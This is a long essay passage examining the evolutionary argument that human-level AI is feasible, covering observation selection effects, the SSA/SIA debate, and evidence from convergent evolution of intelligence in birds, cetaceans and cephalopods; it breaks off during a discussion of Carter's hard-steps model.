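# Convergent evolution of animal intelligence and the evolutionary argument about how hard AI is

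## The argument from evolution to AI and the selection effect that threatens it

Natural selection produced the human brain without foresight, by preserving random variations that helped animals leave descendants. Over several hundred million years of nervous systems, this was enough to produce a species that does mathematics. Some philosophers and computer scientists infer that engineers, who can plan ahead, can probably produce human-level AI before long, an inference called the evolutionary argument. Human-level AI here means a system that matches or exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains of interest.

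The argument's weak point is its evidence. Only an intelligent species can ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, and every such species will find that it evolved on its own planet, however unlikely that was. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) asked how much of the argument survives this problem. Part of their answer uses evidence from convergent evolution in animals, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages. If the last common ancestor of two clever animals (the most recent species from which both descend) was a simple creature, then some kind of intelligence evolved at least twice, and the existence of human observers required only one of those occasions.

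### The argument in Moravec and Chalmers

The roboticist Hans Moravec, then at Stanford, gave an early version of the argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). Vertebrates and molluscs both include species that he counted as intelligent, although their common ancestor had only a primitive nerve net, and he took this as a sign that intelligence might be easier to construct than people assumed. He also compared AI research with early aviation. Birds, bats and insects had already shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but inventors such as Samuel Langley, with his steam-powered aircraft, lacked enough power for the weight. Once engines supplied it, people surpassed biological flight within a few decades. Moravec thought the computers of 1976 fell short of the human nervous system by a factor of about a million and that electronics could close the gap in ten years.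 He argued that the animal examples should make researchers confident of matching natural intelligence "in short order".

Moravec softened that phrase when he revised the essay. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978) refers to a time span like that of other technological accomplishments. The revision also states the underlying principle that if a device is too difficult for human technology to build, we should not expect to find it in the biological world, and that whatever we do find there cannot be impossibly difficult to design. This rule is reasonable for wings or eyes, but most of the later dispute concerns whether it holds for intelligence.

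In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution did so, then we can produce AI before long. He concluded that there will be AI before long unless some "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it. By "before long" he meant within centuries. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

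Chalmers also listed ways to resist the argument, one of which was to hold that evolution needed "an enormous amount of luck". He inserted the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises, which limits them to what evolution did without supernatural help or extraordinary luck. This makes it easier to accept that engineers could do the same, but it moves the doubt about luck into the other premise, because a person who thinks intelligence was a fluke will now deny that evolution produced it nonmiraculously. Chalmers still found that premise plausible. In most fields that would be a reasonable judgment, since an explanation that relies on an enormous coincidence is usually a bad one.

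### Two versions and the premise they share

Nothing so far settles how the engineers would go about their work. They might copy evolution's method or use some entirely different one. Shulman and Bostrom therefore distinguished two versions of the evolutionary argument. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
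- If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
- Therefore engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

Some possible algorithms would produce human-level intelligence on feasible hardware, and the argument assumes that a search can find one without too much difficulty. Whether it can depends on facts nobody knows, such as how often one small improvement to a mediocre design leads to another.

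Shulman and Bostrom accept that evolution produced human intelligence and are willing to grant that engineers will solve problems that are not extremely difficult. They are warier of inferring from evolution's success that engineers can succeed too. Someone might defend that inference by pointing to the growth of human problem-solving skill or to AI researchers' ability to find new methods. But evidence for such optimism has to come from outside the history of life. Merely assuming that engineers can match evolution at making minds assumes a large part of the conclusion. And someone who assumes that engineers can solve even problems that defeat blind search doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because it would then make no difference whether intelligence was hard to evolve.

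Independent support might come from comparing evolution with engineering. In the slides for his talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman named fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that were relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for modern civilization. Humans have theories and can search in a directed way, so he treated evolution's achievements as an upper bound on how hard a problem is for engineers, with the true difficulty probably well below it. But evolution also had advantages, including far more trials than any laboratory runs. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth.

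Moravec met doubts on this point almost at once. The unsigned *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), from a computer file labelled with the initials of Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, warn that the AI ideas of the day might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the available processing power. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. The two men disagreed about what engineers lacked, and evidence about octopuses could not have settled that disagreement.

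The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, asks less of the engineers' ingenuity. It keeps the premises that evolution produced human intelligence and that this was non-hard, and then turns to computing power:

- Before long we will be able to run genetic algorithms (programs that vary a population of candidate solutions, keep the better ones and repeat) on computers fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, the optimization that natural selection carried out in our ancestry, for any evolutionary process that was non-hard.
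- Therefore we will before long be able to obtain some of evolution's results this way, including systems with human-level intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom judged in 2012 that a straightforward rerun of evolution was far out of reach, and that this version would need cleverer search to reduce the computation enormously. Like the other version, it also depends on the claim that human intelligence was non-hard to evolve, and more heavily than it may seem to. A computer that reproduced one Earth's worth of evolution could be expected to yield intelligence only if one Earth's worth is usually enough. If Earth was instead the lucky one among a vast number of planets, engineers would have to simulate a vast number of planets, and the computation required would grow in proportion.

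### What every civilization sees

Shulman and Bostrom use two scenarios to test whether we can infer from our own existence how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

In the *Non-hard Intelligence* scenario, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, because there are many simple algorithms for intelligence and evolution finds them easily. Human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life. In the *Hard Intelligence* scenario, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution needs extraordinary luck to produce human-level intelligence, which develops on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life.

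Suppose the members of each evolved civilization look back at the history of their own planet. In both the Non-hard and Hard scenarios, all of them find that evolution produced intelligence there, because the planets where it failed to do so have nobody to report the failure. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only situations containing observers can be observed. A survey of only lottery winners has the same bias, since every respondent has won, whatever the odds were.

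Shulman's slides illustrate this by comparing intelligence with sonar. Humans could presumably have evolved on a planet without bats, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find any. Finding it is therefore evidence that it is not that hard. Intelligent creatures, however, will find that intelligence evolved no matter how hard it was. An engineer therefore can't infer that the two were about equally difficult just because both evolved on Earth. Moravec's comparison with flight has the same problem. Birds and insects are good evidence that flight is not terribly hard to evolve, because our being here to notice them does not depend on their having wings. It does depend on our having minds, so our own intelligence is not similar evidence.

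The objection removes one reason for thinking intelligence was easy to evolve, but it doesn't show that it was hard. The Hard scenario remains possible, and how plausible it is depends on how a person should reason from the fact of their own existence. The two leading theories on that question disagree.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class. A reference class is a set of observers, such as "humans" or "intelligent beings", and the rule does not specify which set to use. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković (2003) explain in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that "as if" is shorthand for a recommendation about conditional probabilities. The rule does not involve believing that a physical lottery placed you in your body.

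Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), the fact that you exist is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. On the usual reading, the boost is proportional, so twice as many observers means twice the probability. Shulman and Bostrom always combine this rule with SSA and call the combination "SIA".

They show how the two differ with an example called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You know all this, and then discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

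Take SSA first, with a reference class that includes everyone God made. Before you see the room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because in either case every member of the class is in your position. The number then changes things. Given heads, a random person is certain to be in rooms 1 to 10. Given tails, the chance is 10 in 1,000, or 1/100. By Bayes' theorem,

P(heads | rooms 1–10) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101.

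Under SIA, you assign ordinary probabilities to the possible worlds, multiply each by the number of observers in it whose situation is indistinguishable from yours, and rescale so that the total is 1. Before you see your room number, ten people are in your situation if the coin landed heads and a thousand if it landed tails, so tails is a hundred times as likely. Once you know that you are in one of the first ten rooms, ten people share your situation either way, so heads has probability 1/2.

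| | Probability of heads before seeing the room number | Probability of heads after seeing a number from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The SSA figure also depends on who is in the reference class. If the class contains only people who already know they are in the first ten rooms, learning that you are in one of them gives you no information, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. The SIA figure does not depend on the reference class. Widening the class makes a hypothesis more probable in proportion to the observers it adds, but it also reduces the share of observers who are in your exact position, and the two effects cancel exactly.

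### What the two rules imply about evolution

Under SSA, with "evolved intelligent beings" as the reference class, every member of the class lives in a civilization that evolved, in both scenarios. Observing that our own civilization evolved is therefore equally probable on both hypotheses and doesn't change the odds between them. The same rule can change the odds for a trait that observers could do without. If you start out evenly divided between the hypothesis that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers like us and the hypothesis that it exists on all of them, learning that Earth has it makes the second a hundred times as likely as the first.

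SSA is neutral between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence only if the universe is large enough to contain some civilizations under either. With odds of 1 in 10^1000 in the Hard scenario, a universe no bigger than the part we can see would almost certainly contain no observers. Bostrom and Ćirković describe a toy cosmology in which a theory gives only a 10^-30 chance that any observers arise, and there our existence is a strong reason to reject the theory, even without SIA. A large enough universe is plausible, since Bostrom and Ćirković report that cosmologists agree the universe is enormous and that probably a majority think it infinite.

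Other things being equal, Non-hard Intelligence implies about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as the Hard scenario does. Under SIA, a person who began with even odds should therefore consider it about 10^1000 times as likely. Hardly any evidence could outweigh this. Even if everything we know about biology favoured the Hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still be about 10^976 to one against it. Shulman and Bostrom remark that a believer in SIA should in that case happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the Hard scenario is false.

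They add some qualifications, because SIA favours hypotheses with more observers who have *our* observations, and the number of such observers can differ from the number of civilizations. Humans appeared some 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence arose quickly and reliably everywhere, few civilizations would appear so late, which suggests that intelligence is moderately difficult to evolve. We also see no signs of other civilizations, and if intelligent life were common, one of them might have colonized the Earth before humans could evolve. SIA then favours explanations on which civilizations are common but undetected, perhaps because interstellar travel is impossible or because they destroy themselves first. And if computer simulations of people can be conscious, simulated observers with our experiences might vastly outnumber biological ones. In that case SIA favours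 intelligence evolving often enough for advanced civilizations to control a large share of the resources for running simulations, but gives little extra support to its being more common than that. Taken together, these points allow intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as 1 in 10^1000.

### Is SIA too good to be true?

This result greatly helps the evolutionary argument, but many people find it suspicious. Shulman and Bostrom concede that it may seem objectionable to draw such strong empirical conclusions on "seemingly almost a priori grounds". How readily nervous systems evolve into brains like ours seems to be a question for biologists, yet assuming SIA almost settles it before anyone examines the biological evidence.

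Bostrom and Ćirković illustrate the objection with a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates that they consider equally plausible. One theory implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the more populous theory a trillion times as likely. Bostrom and Ćirković consider this almost a refutation of SIA. Shulman and Bostrom add that anyone who gives even a small finite probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it after applying SIA.

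The physicist Ken Olum, whom Bostrom and Ćirković were answering, accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories started out equally probable, but he doubts that they would. If a stranger offered to repay you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you would refuse. You would still refuse if he promised ten million, so your trust must fall as the promised sum rises. Theories that posit a very large universe may deserve a similar discount. Bostrom and Ćirković have the better argument here. They reply that scientists prefer fewer assumptions but have no similar bias against large amounts of matter. They also change the story so that both theories posit a universe of the same size and differ only in how densely observers populate it. A discount for size then makes no difference between the theories, and the philosopher is as presumptuous as before.

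Other defenders of SIA mainly attack the Doomsday argument, which uses SSA to predict that humanity will die out sooner than we would otherwise think. In Bostrom and Ćirković's figures, about 70 billion humans have been born so far. If the final total is 200 billion, a random human has about a 35% chance of being among the first 70 billion. If it is 200 trillion, the chance is a thousand times smaller, so our early position favours the smaller total by a thousand to one. SIA gives the larger total a thousand times more weight, which cancels this effect exactly.

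*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, an article in the journal Synthese, argues that no alternative to the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) works. It borrows a case from Bostrom in which Adam and Eve, the only people so far, know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. They resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Without SIA, being among the first two of billions is so improbable that Adam should expect the deer to appear. This is surely a more embarrassing result than the presumptuous philosopher. Bostrom and Ćirković try to avoid it by letting the reference class vary with what an observer knows, which would leave the Doomsday argument inconclusive even without SIA. The Synthese article counters that shrinking the class in this way ignores plain evidence, since an early birth is more likely in a short history than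 in a long one.

Other defences of SIA are gentler. *Suspicious arguments regarding cow counting*, a blog post, denies that SIA is biased towards large worlds and suggests that our usual reasoning is biased towards small ones. That is a fair answer to the charge of bias, but it gives no independent reason to think ordinary reasoning is wrong by a factor of 10^1000. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, considers the philosopher's conclusion a drawback worth accepting for a simple theory that solves many other puzzles.

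SIA and SSA both have implications that are hard to believe, so it would be rash to rely entirely on either, and a little uncertainty about which is right greatly reduces the enormous odds that SIA gives in favour of Non-hard Intelligence. For example, someone might start with even odds between the Hard and Non-hard scenarios and give each rule a 50% chance of being right. The probability of Hard Intelligence is practically zero if SIA is right and remains 1/2 if SSA is right. The simple average is 1/4, which makes the odds three to one in favour of Non-hard Intelligence.

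Chalmers took a similarly moderate position. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he described himself as fairly sympathetic to SIA, but he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because he worried about observer effects and the complexity of evolution. He preferred to rest the case for AI mainly on the prospect of emulating a human brain. Anyone who wants to rely on evolution more than he did, without relying on SIA, needs evidence that observers were not bound to find. The obvious place to look for it is among animals that are not our ancestors.

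## Which kinds of intelligence evolved more than once

Two species can share an ability because they inherited it or because their ancestors evolved it separately. To tell which, biologists try to work out what the last common ancestor was like. Brains rarely fossilize, but the inside of a skull shows a brain's rough size and shape. From this, palaeontologists estimate the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for an animal of that body size. An average mammal has an EQ of 1. The measure is crude, since a lineage can raise its EQ just by evolving a smaller body, but in many groups of animals, species with a high EQ tend to use tools, solve problems and have complicated social lives.

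*Children of time* (Mussini, 2023) surveys the fossil and anatomical evidence for the animals that people usually consider the cleverest. Most of the figures below come from it.

| Group | Split from the human line | Early brain | When larger or more complex brains appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| New World monkeys | Over 36 million years ago | EQ about 1 | Within the last 27 million years; EQ above 3 in capuchins and spider monkeys |
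| Whales and dolphins | Late Cretaceous, over 66 million years ago | EQ 0.465 in the ancestor shared with hippos | EQ about 1.4 some 35 million years ago; 4 to 5 in living dolphins |
| Elephants | Late Cretaceous | EQ about 0.2 in an early relative | From 30 million years ago; about ten times the early figure by 8 million years ago |
| Parrots | About 324 million years ago | That of a lizard-like animal | Probably 30 to 40 million years ago |
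| Crows and their relatives (corvids) | About 324 million years ago | That of a lizard-like animal | Probably within the last 15 million years |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | Nearly 600 million years ago | Probably no brain at all | Mostly within the last 250 million years |

### Six groups of clever animals

The common ancestor of all monkeys and apes probably had a brain about as large, relative to its body, as a tarsier's. Tarsiers are small, solitary primates that don't use tools. Capuchins in South America now use stones as tools and learn to do so from one another. In Africa and Asia, baboons, macaques and apes probably each evolved high general intelligence separately. These are the least independent cases, because all these animals inherited grasping hands and a primate brain.

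The ancestors of whales and elephants had small brains for their bodies, and the first fully aquatic whales still did. Brain size rose when modern whales appeared, and rose again 15 to 20 million years ago in the group that includes dolphins, whose EQs are now higher than those of any primate except humans. Dolphins do well on memory tests, and some populations pass on tool use. Wild elephants make few tools other than fly swats from branches, but captive ones can use unfamiliar tools with their trunks, and elephants have excellent memories. An extinct dwarf elephant from Sicily reached an EQ of about 4, although it is unclear how much of that reflects intelligence rather than its shrunken body.

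Parrots and corvids have encephalization quotients similar to those of apes, but they evolved them differently. Parrots' bodies shrank relative to their brains, while corvids' bodies and brains both grew, with their brains growing faster. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) describes ravens that turn down a small reward for a tool or token they can use the next day to get a larger reward. In Sydney, cockatoos learned to open household waste bins, and the habit spread from bird to bird through 44 suburbs.

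Octopuses and cuttlefish are the most distantly related of these animals. Octopuses solve puzzles and navigate from memory, and one species carries shelters for later use. Unlike the other clever animals, they are all short-lived and mostly solitary.

### What the experiments found

Shulman and Bostrom cite Betty, a New Caledonian crow kept at Oxford. In an experiment reported in 2002, Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik gave Betty and a male crow a hooked wire and a straight one for lifting a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. When the male took the hooked wire away, Betty bent the straight one into a hook. The researchers then supplied only straight wire, and in nine of ten valid trials Betty bent it and retrieved the food. She appeared to have worked out what shape she needed without any training in bending wire.

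Betty's wire hooks are no longer strong evidence of sudden insight. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild New Caledonian crows bend pliable twigs into curved tools as part of their normal behaviour. Betty came from the wild, so she may have been applying a familiar technique to a new material, though doing this with garden wire still took some flexibility.

One feat by one bird can't establish much, and a broader comparison needs many tasks. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted tests that other researchers had designed for chimpanzees, orangutans and small children. They gave eight hand-raised ravens nine tasks about the physical world and six about the social world, at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months of age. One bird stopped cooperating in the second round. In a typical task, the experimenter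 hid food under one of three cups, swapped the cups around and let the raven peck at its choice. Other tasks required the bird to pick the larger of two piles of food or to follow a person's pointing finger.

The ravens had their full range of skills by four months of age. They scored similarly to adult apes on tasks about quantities, causes, social learning, communication and what the researchers called theory of mind, meaning an understanding of what others see or intend. They did worse than the apes on spatial tasks.

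The result is impressive, but "as clever as an ape" is a generous summary. Only seven birds finished the tests, all from four pairs of siblings, and the people who tested them had also raised them. The "theory of mind" tasks were simple ones, such as looking up when a person looks up, which Pika and colleagues regard as only a precursor of the full ability. They also mention that two kinds of monkey, baboons and long-tailed macaques, had scored about as well as great apes on the original tests. The tests may therefore be poor at separating very clever animals from moderately clever ones.

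Cuttlefish have taken a version of the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one marshmallow at once or wait and get two. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, Schnell and colleagues (2021) gave juvenile cuttlefish a choice between less-preferred food now and better food later. Six took part, and their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, comparable to those of some large-brained vertebrates. According to the University of Cambridge, two more refused to participate. The researchers also trained the animals to associate one of two stimuli with a reward, then switched the reward to the other. The cuttlefish that waited longest were also the best learners, although a correlation among six animals is weak evidence.

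Cuttlefish and primates are very distantly related, but they may have evolved similar self-control for different reasons. Patience might help primates deal with companions or make tools. In an account from the Marine Biological Laboratory, researchers speculate that cuttlefish evolved it because waiting lets them forage more efficiently.

*Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* reports similar evidence about memory. In the experiment, one kind of prey became available again after an hour and a preferred kind only after three hours, each in its own place. To choose well, a cuttlefish had to remember what it had eaten, where, and how long ago. Researchers call this "episodic-like" memory because they cannot tell whether the animal relives the event, as a person might.

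### How birds and mammals built similar brains

Biologists argued for decades about whether birds and mammals inherited the brain circuits behind their similar behaviour from their common ancestor. If they had, the similarity would be weaker evidence of convergence. Mammals have a neocortex, an outer sheet of neurons in six layers, and anatomists long thought that advanced cognition required one. For complex cognition, birds instead use what look like unstructured clusters of neurons. Both the neocortex and these clusters belong to the pallium, a part of the vertebrate forebrain.

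In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that circuits in one of these bird regions, the dorsal ventricular ridge, resembled those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos, found that the two structures grow from different parts of the pallium, and concluded that they had evolved independently.

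Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes three studies, published in *Science* that February, that combined the two approaches. Fernando García-Moreno's team tracked when each type of neuron formed in the palliums of chick, mouse and gecko embryos, and where it ended up. The adult circuits were remarkably alike, as Karten had said. But the circuits developed at different times, in a different order and in different regions in birds and mammals, which favours Puelles's view.

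In the second study, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues sequenced RNA from individual cells to find out which genes each cell was using. They too found that birds and mice have similar circuits in the pallium, made from different types of neuron. They also found that bird neurons from different parts of the embryo can mature into the same type. Similarity between adult neurons is therefore a poor guide to whether two species inherited them from a common ancestor.

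Birds and mammals did inherit some components. Their inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other neurons, are similar. In the third study, Nikolai Hecker and Niklas Kempynck used deep learning to compare the DNA that controls brain development. They found that humans, mice and chickens share some stretches of this DNA that influence the neocortex or the dorsal ventricular ridge. Specialists still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was closer to the truth. The evidence so far suggests that both groups inherited some cell types and genetic switches from their common ancestor, and that each lineage evolved its own circuits for complex cognition.

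Güntürkün and his co-authors looked for what the finished brains have in common. They propose four features that clever birds and mammals evolved separately:

- many neurons in the associative parts of the pallium, which lie between the areas for sensing and the areas for movement;
- a region that does the work of the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and control;
- a dense supply to the associative areas of dopamine, a chemical that signals whether an action succeeded;
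- working memory that depends on short, changing bursts of neural activity.

Birds pack roughly twice as many neurons into a given volume as primates do, which helps explain how a crow can be intelligent with a brain of about ten grams. A chimpanzee still has far more neurons in its pallium, about 7.4 billion, compared with about 1.2 billion in a raven and 1.28 billion in a kea, a New Zealand parrot. The counts are about equal only if one compares the crow's associative neurons with the chimpanzee's prefrontal neurons. Güntürkün and colleagues admit that this comparison is not quite fair, because chimpanzees also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex.

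They call the list speculative. Crocodiles also have a tiny version of the birds' "prefrontal" region, so the region may have begun to evolve before birds did. But birds seem to manage complex cognition in a region without the layers of a neocortex, which makes it hard to argue that a neocortex is necessary.

### Is it the same intelligence?

The octopus nervous system looks nothing like either of these. Most of its neurons are in the arms, and an amputated arm continues to explore in complex ways. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) use this example to challenge the practice of saying that distant species evolved "the same" cognition. Psychologists took ideas such as planning and executive control from the study of humans, then looked for them in other animals. Barton and Barrett point out that people call crows "feathered apes" but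 don't describe humans by comparison with crows.

Their deeper objection is that thinking can't be separated from the body. In one experiment, three species of primate watched sleight-of-hand tricks, and how well they predicted the outcome depended on how opposable their thumbs were. Human babies who fail a classic test of tracking a hidden object may pass if someone puts weights on their arms or stands them up. If a supposedly abstract ability depends this much on the body, a raven and an orangutan with equal scores may be doing quite different things.

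This is a good reason to distrust rankings of species on a single scale of intelligence, but a weaker objection to convergence itself, which Barton and Barrett accept at the level of behaviour. They note that vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods evolved complex central brains independently, and that all three can move in complicated ways. The ability to solve certain kinds of problem flexibly evolved repeatedly, even if the mechanism was not the same each time.

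### Does evolution tend towards intelligence?

In a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued that intelligence is as inevitable an outcome of evolution as camera eyes, which octopuses and vertebrates evolved separately. He acknowledged that this makes the failure to detect intelligent aliens rather strange.

The astronomer Charles Lineweaver thinks the comparison with eyes fails because eyes of the same type appear in several lineages, but human-like intelligence has appeared in only one. In his view, larger brains in some other animals do not show that evolution was heading towards human-like intelligence. He also cites the octopus, whose ancestors split from ours almost 600 million years ago and have produced no technological species since.

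In reply to the point about octopuses, Mussini argues convincingly that their intelligence is more recent than their lineage, so they have had far less than 600 million years as intelligent animals to develop technology. The earliest cephalopods had shells and probably had simple brains like that of the living nautilus, a ring of nerve tissue around the gullet. Complex brains evolved after their descendants lost or reduced their shells, which exposed them to predators and let them move into more varied habitats. The vampire squid, an early branch of the octopus line, still has a fairly small, smooth brain, and the most elaborate folded brains probably evolved several times among coastal octopuses. Dolphins are a harder case because their ancestors had large brains before the human and chimpanzee lines separated, but without hands or fire they would have had trouble developing technology however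 intelligent they were.

Still, only humans have open-ended cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps the improvements of the last and adds its own. Chimpanzees and whales have traditions, but these do not build up in this way. New Caledonian crows come closest among birds, since the regional variants of their tools look like successive modifications of an older design. There is also some evidence of cumulative culture in Neanderthals, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 430,000 years ago. Consistent with this human advantage, children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on the physical tasks in the tests that Pika and colleagues adapted, and much better on the social tasks, which include learning from others.

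Mussini argues that cumulative culture was nevertheless not a very improbable step. It requires general intelligence, social life, tool use and some culture, and by his count at least eight lineages acquired a combination of such traits in about the last hundred million years. The human line then went from an ape-like starting point to civilization in under ten million years. His count is somewhat generous because it includes cephalopods, for which the evidence of social learning is weak, and counts three groups of monkeys and apes separately. We also can't tell from how quickly one lineage completed the last step how many others would ever do so.

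His explanation also differs from Conway Morris's. If intelligence is as likely to fall as to rise in any lineage, but cannot fall below zero, its range will spread upwards over time, and the cleverest species will become cleverer even if selection does not favour intelligence in general. If the number of species also grows exponentially, as Mussini believes it has, more lineages undergo this random walk and extreme cases become common sooner. This would explain why the fossil record lacks earlier candidates. The brainiest dinosaurs, for example, had EQs similar to those of ostriches and chickens. But palaeontologists dispute whether the number of species has grown exponentially.

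Dornhaus (2026), in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, agrees that problem-solving is common and extends the list to insects. Bees can learn abstract concepts, and some wasps recognize one another individually. She thinks human-like intelligence is far less common. If each of roughly ten million species had a chance to evolve it, the success rate would be one in ten million. That figure means little, as she partly concedes, because closely related species are not independent trials and the calculation leaves out extinct species.

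Dornhaus favours sexual selection as the cause of the human mind. In sexual selection, a trait spreads because it attracts mates, even if it does nothing for survival. She points out that many large mammals lived on the African savannah and many primates lived in groups, yet only one lineage developed a human mind, and that early human populations did not grow as their brains did. On her account, the human brain resembles a peacock's tail, an extravagance that could easily have taken another form. Her case rests largely on faults in the alternatives, and she accepts that nobody yet has a tested explanation. Even if she is right, that may not mean such minds are rare. Sexual selection has exaggerated many traits in many animals, and in a world with many clever species it might sometimes exaggerate intelligence.

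## What convergence and timing show after correcting for selection

### Evidence from outside our own ancestry

Under SSA, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random observer, crows and octopuses, like echolocation, are informative because human observers could have evolved without them. Observers will always find that every innovation they needed evolved at least once among their own ancestors, but they won't necessarily find that it also evolved in another lineage. If evolving a crow's brain from a worm's nervous system took extraordinary luck, we would expect to find such brains only in our own lineage.

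Shulman and Bostrom therefore treat convergence as evidence against one way intelligence could be hard to evolve. A person's total credence that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of their credences in each way it could be hard, so ruling one out lowers the total. The numbers below are only illustrative and start with equal credence in four hypotheses about where the hard part lay.

| Where the hard part lay | Before considering convergence | After |
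|---|---|---|
| Before nervous systems | 25% | 33% |
| Between worm and crow | 25% | 0% |
| Between crow and human | 25% | 33% |
| Nowhere | 25% | 33% |

The total credence in hardness falls only from 75% to 67%. Someone who started with 70% on the stretch between worm and crow, and 10% on each alternative, would drop further, from 90% to the same 67%. Shulman therefore warns in his slides that the likelihood ratios are "not extreme" and that the answer depends on a person's starting credences.

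The change is more useful to an engineer, who already has computers and doesn't need to evolve a living cell. If we count only difficulties that arose after the first nervous systems, the credence in hardness falls from 50% to 33% in the same table.

### Luck that clever animals share with us

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that animal brains might run on algorithms that are hard to scale up to human level, much as chess programs beat every human at chess with methods that do not easily extend to other tasks. If so, we could infer little about human brains from how easily crow brains evolved. No other lineage has reached a robustly human level, so convergence provides no direct evidence about the step from animal to human intelligence.

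All the clever animals also evolved on the same planet, with the same Sun and geology. If those conditions were lucky, that luck would rarely correspond to a problem in designing AI. Their shared ancestry is more troubling, because even the wormlike ancestor of humans and octopuses already had neurons. The eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies, for example, all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, such as PAX6, which their common ancestor already had. Biologists often cite these eyes as a model case of convergence, and their anatomies are very different, so shared inheritance can make traits look more independent than they are. Some obscure feature of the earliest nervous systems might similarly have made every later clever brain possible, and evolution might have needed extraordinary luck to find it.

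If so, engineers are still better placed than evolution was. Billions of living animals have inherited the feature, whatever it is, and Shulman points out that researchers can dissect and study animal nervous systems.

The lack of a second technological species is only weak evidence that the path from crow to human intelligence is hard. If it were easy, several species might have taken it, but humans have driven many species to extinction and firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. Had another species got there first, it would probably have done the same to our ancestors. Most civilizations would then find themselves alone on their planet even if the path were easy. The first intelligent species might leave room for another if it couldn't handle tools, but among the clever animals only whales and dolphins seem to have that problem.

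Several apparently independent cases of intelligence in mammals and birds may depend on a more recent accident, the mass extinction 66 million years ago. Older surveys of fossil brains suggest that relative brain size hardly rose while dinosaurs dominated the land, and began to climb after the extinction. Perhaps the dinosaurs kept other animals in ways of life that did not reward intelligence. If so, the intelligence of ravens, elephants and people required an extinction severe enough to remove the dinosaurs but mild enough to spare these animals' ancestors.

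Octopuses may be an exception, since the extinction may not have affected sea life in the same way. Their soft bodies rarely fossilize, so it is hard to check when their brains grew. Even if the objection is correct for mammals and birds, it concerns which animals got an opportunity, not how hard an intelligent brain is to design. It is a better reason to doubt that intelligence is common on other planets than to doubt that engineers can build it.

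### Picking locks against the clock

The dates of evolutionary events give evidence about periods that convergence doesn't cover. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that human evolution depended on a few "hard steps", which are necessary evolutionary changes whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable.

The economist Robin Hanson explained the consequences with an analogy that Shulman and Bostrom quote. A person has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, one after another, and we hear only about people who succeed. Without the time limit, the locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In a typical success, the two easy locks take about as long as usual, while the three hard ones take roughly a quarter to a third of an hour each. Even a lock that would normally take a million years would be opened in a similar time, because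 we never hear from people who ran out of time.

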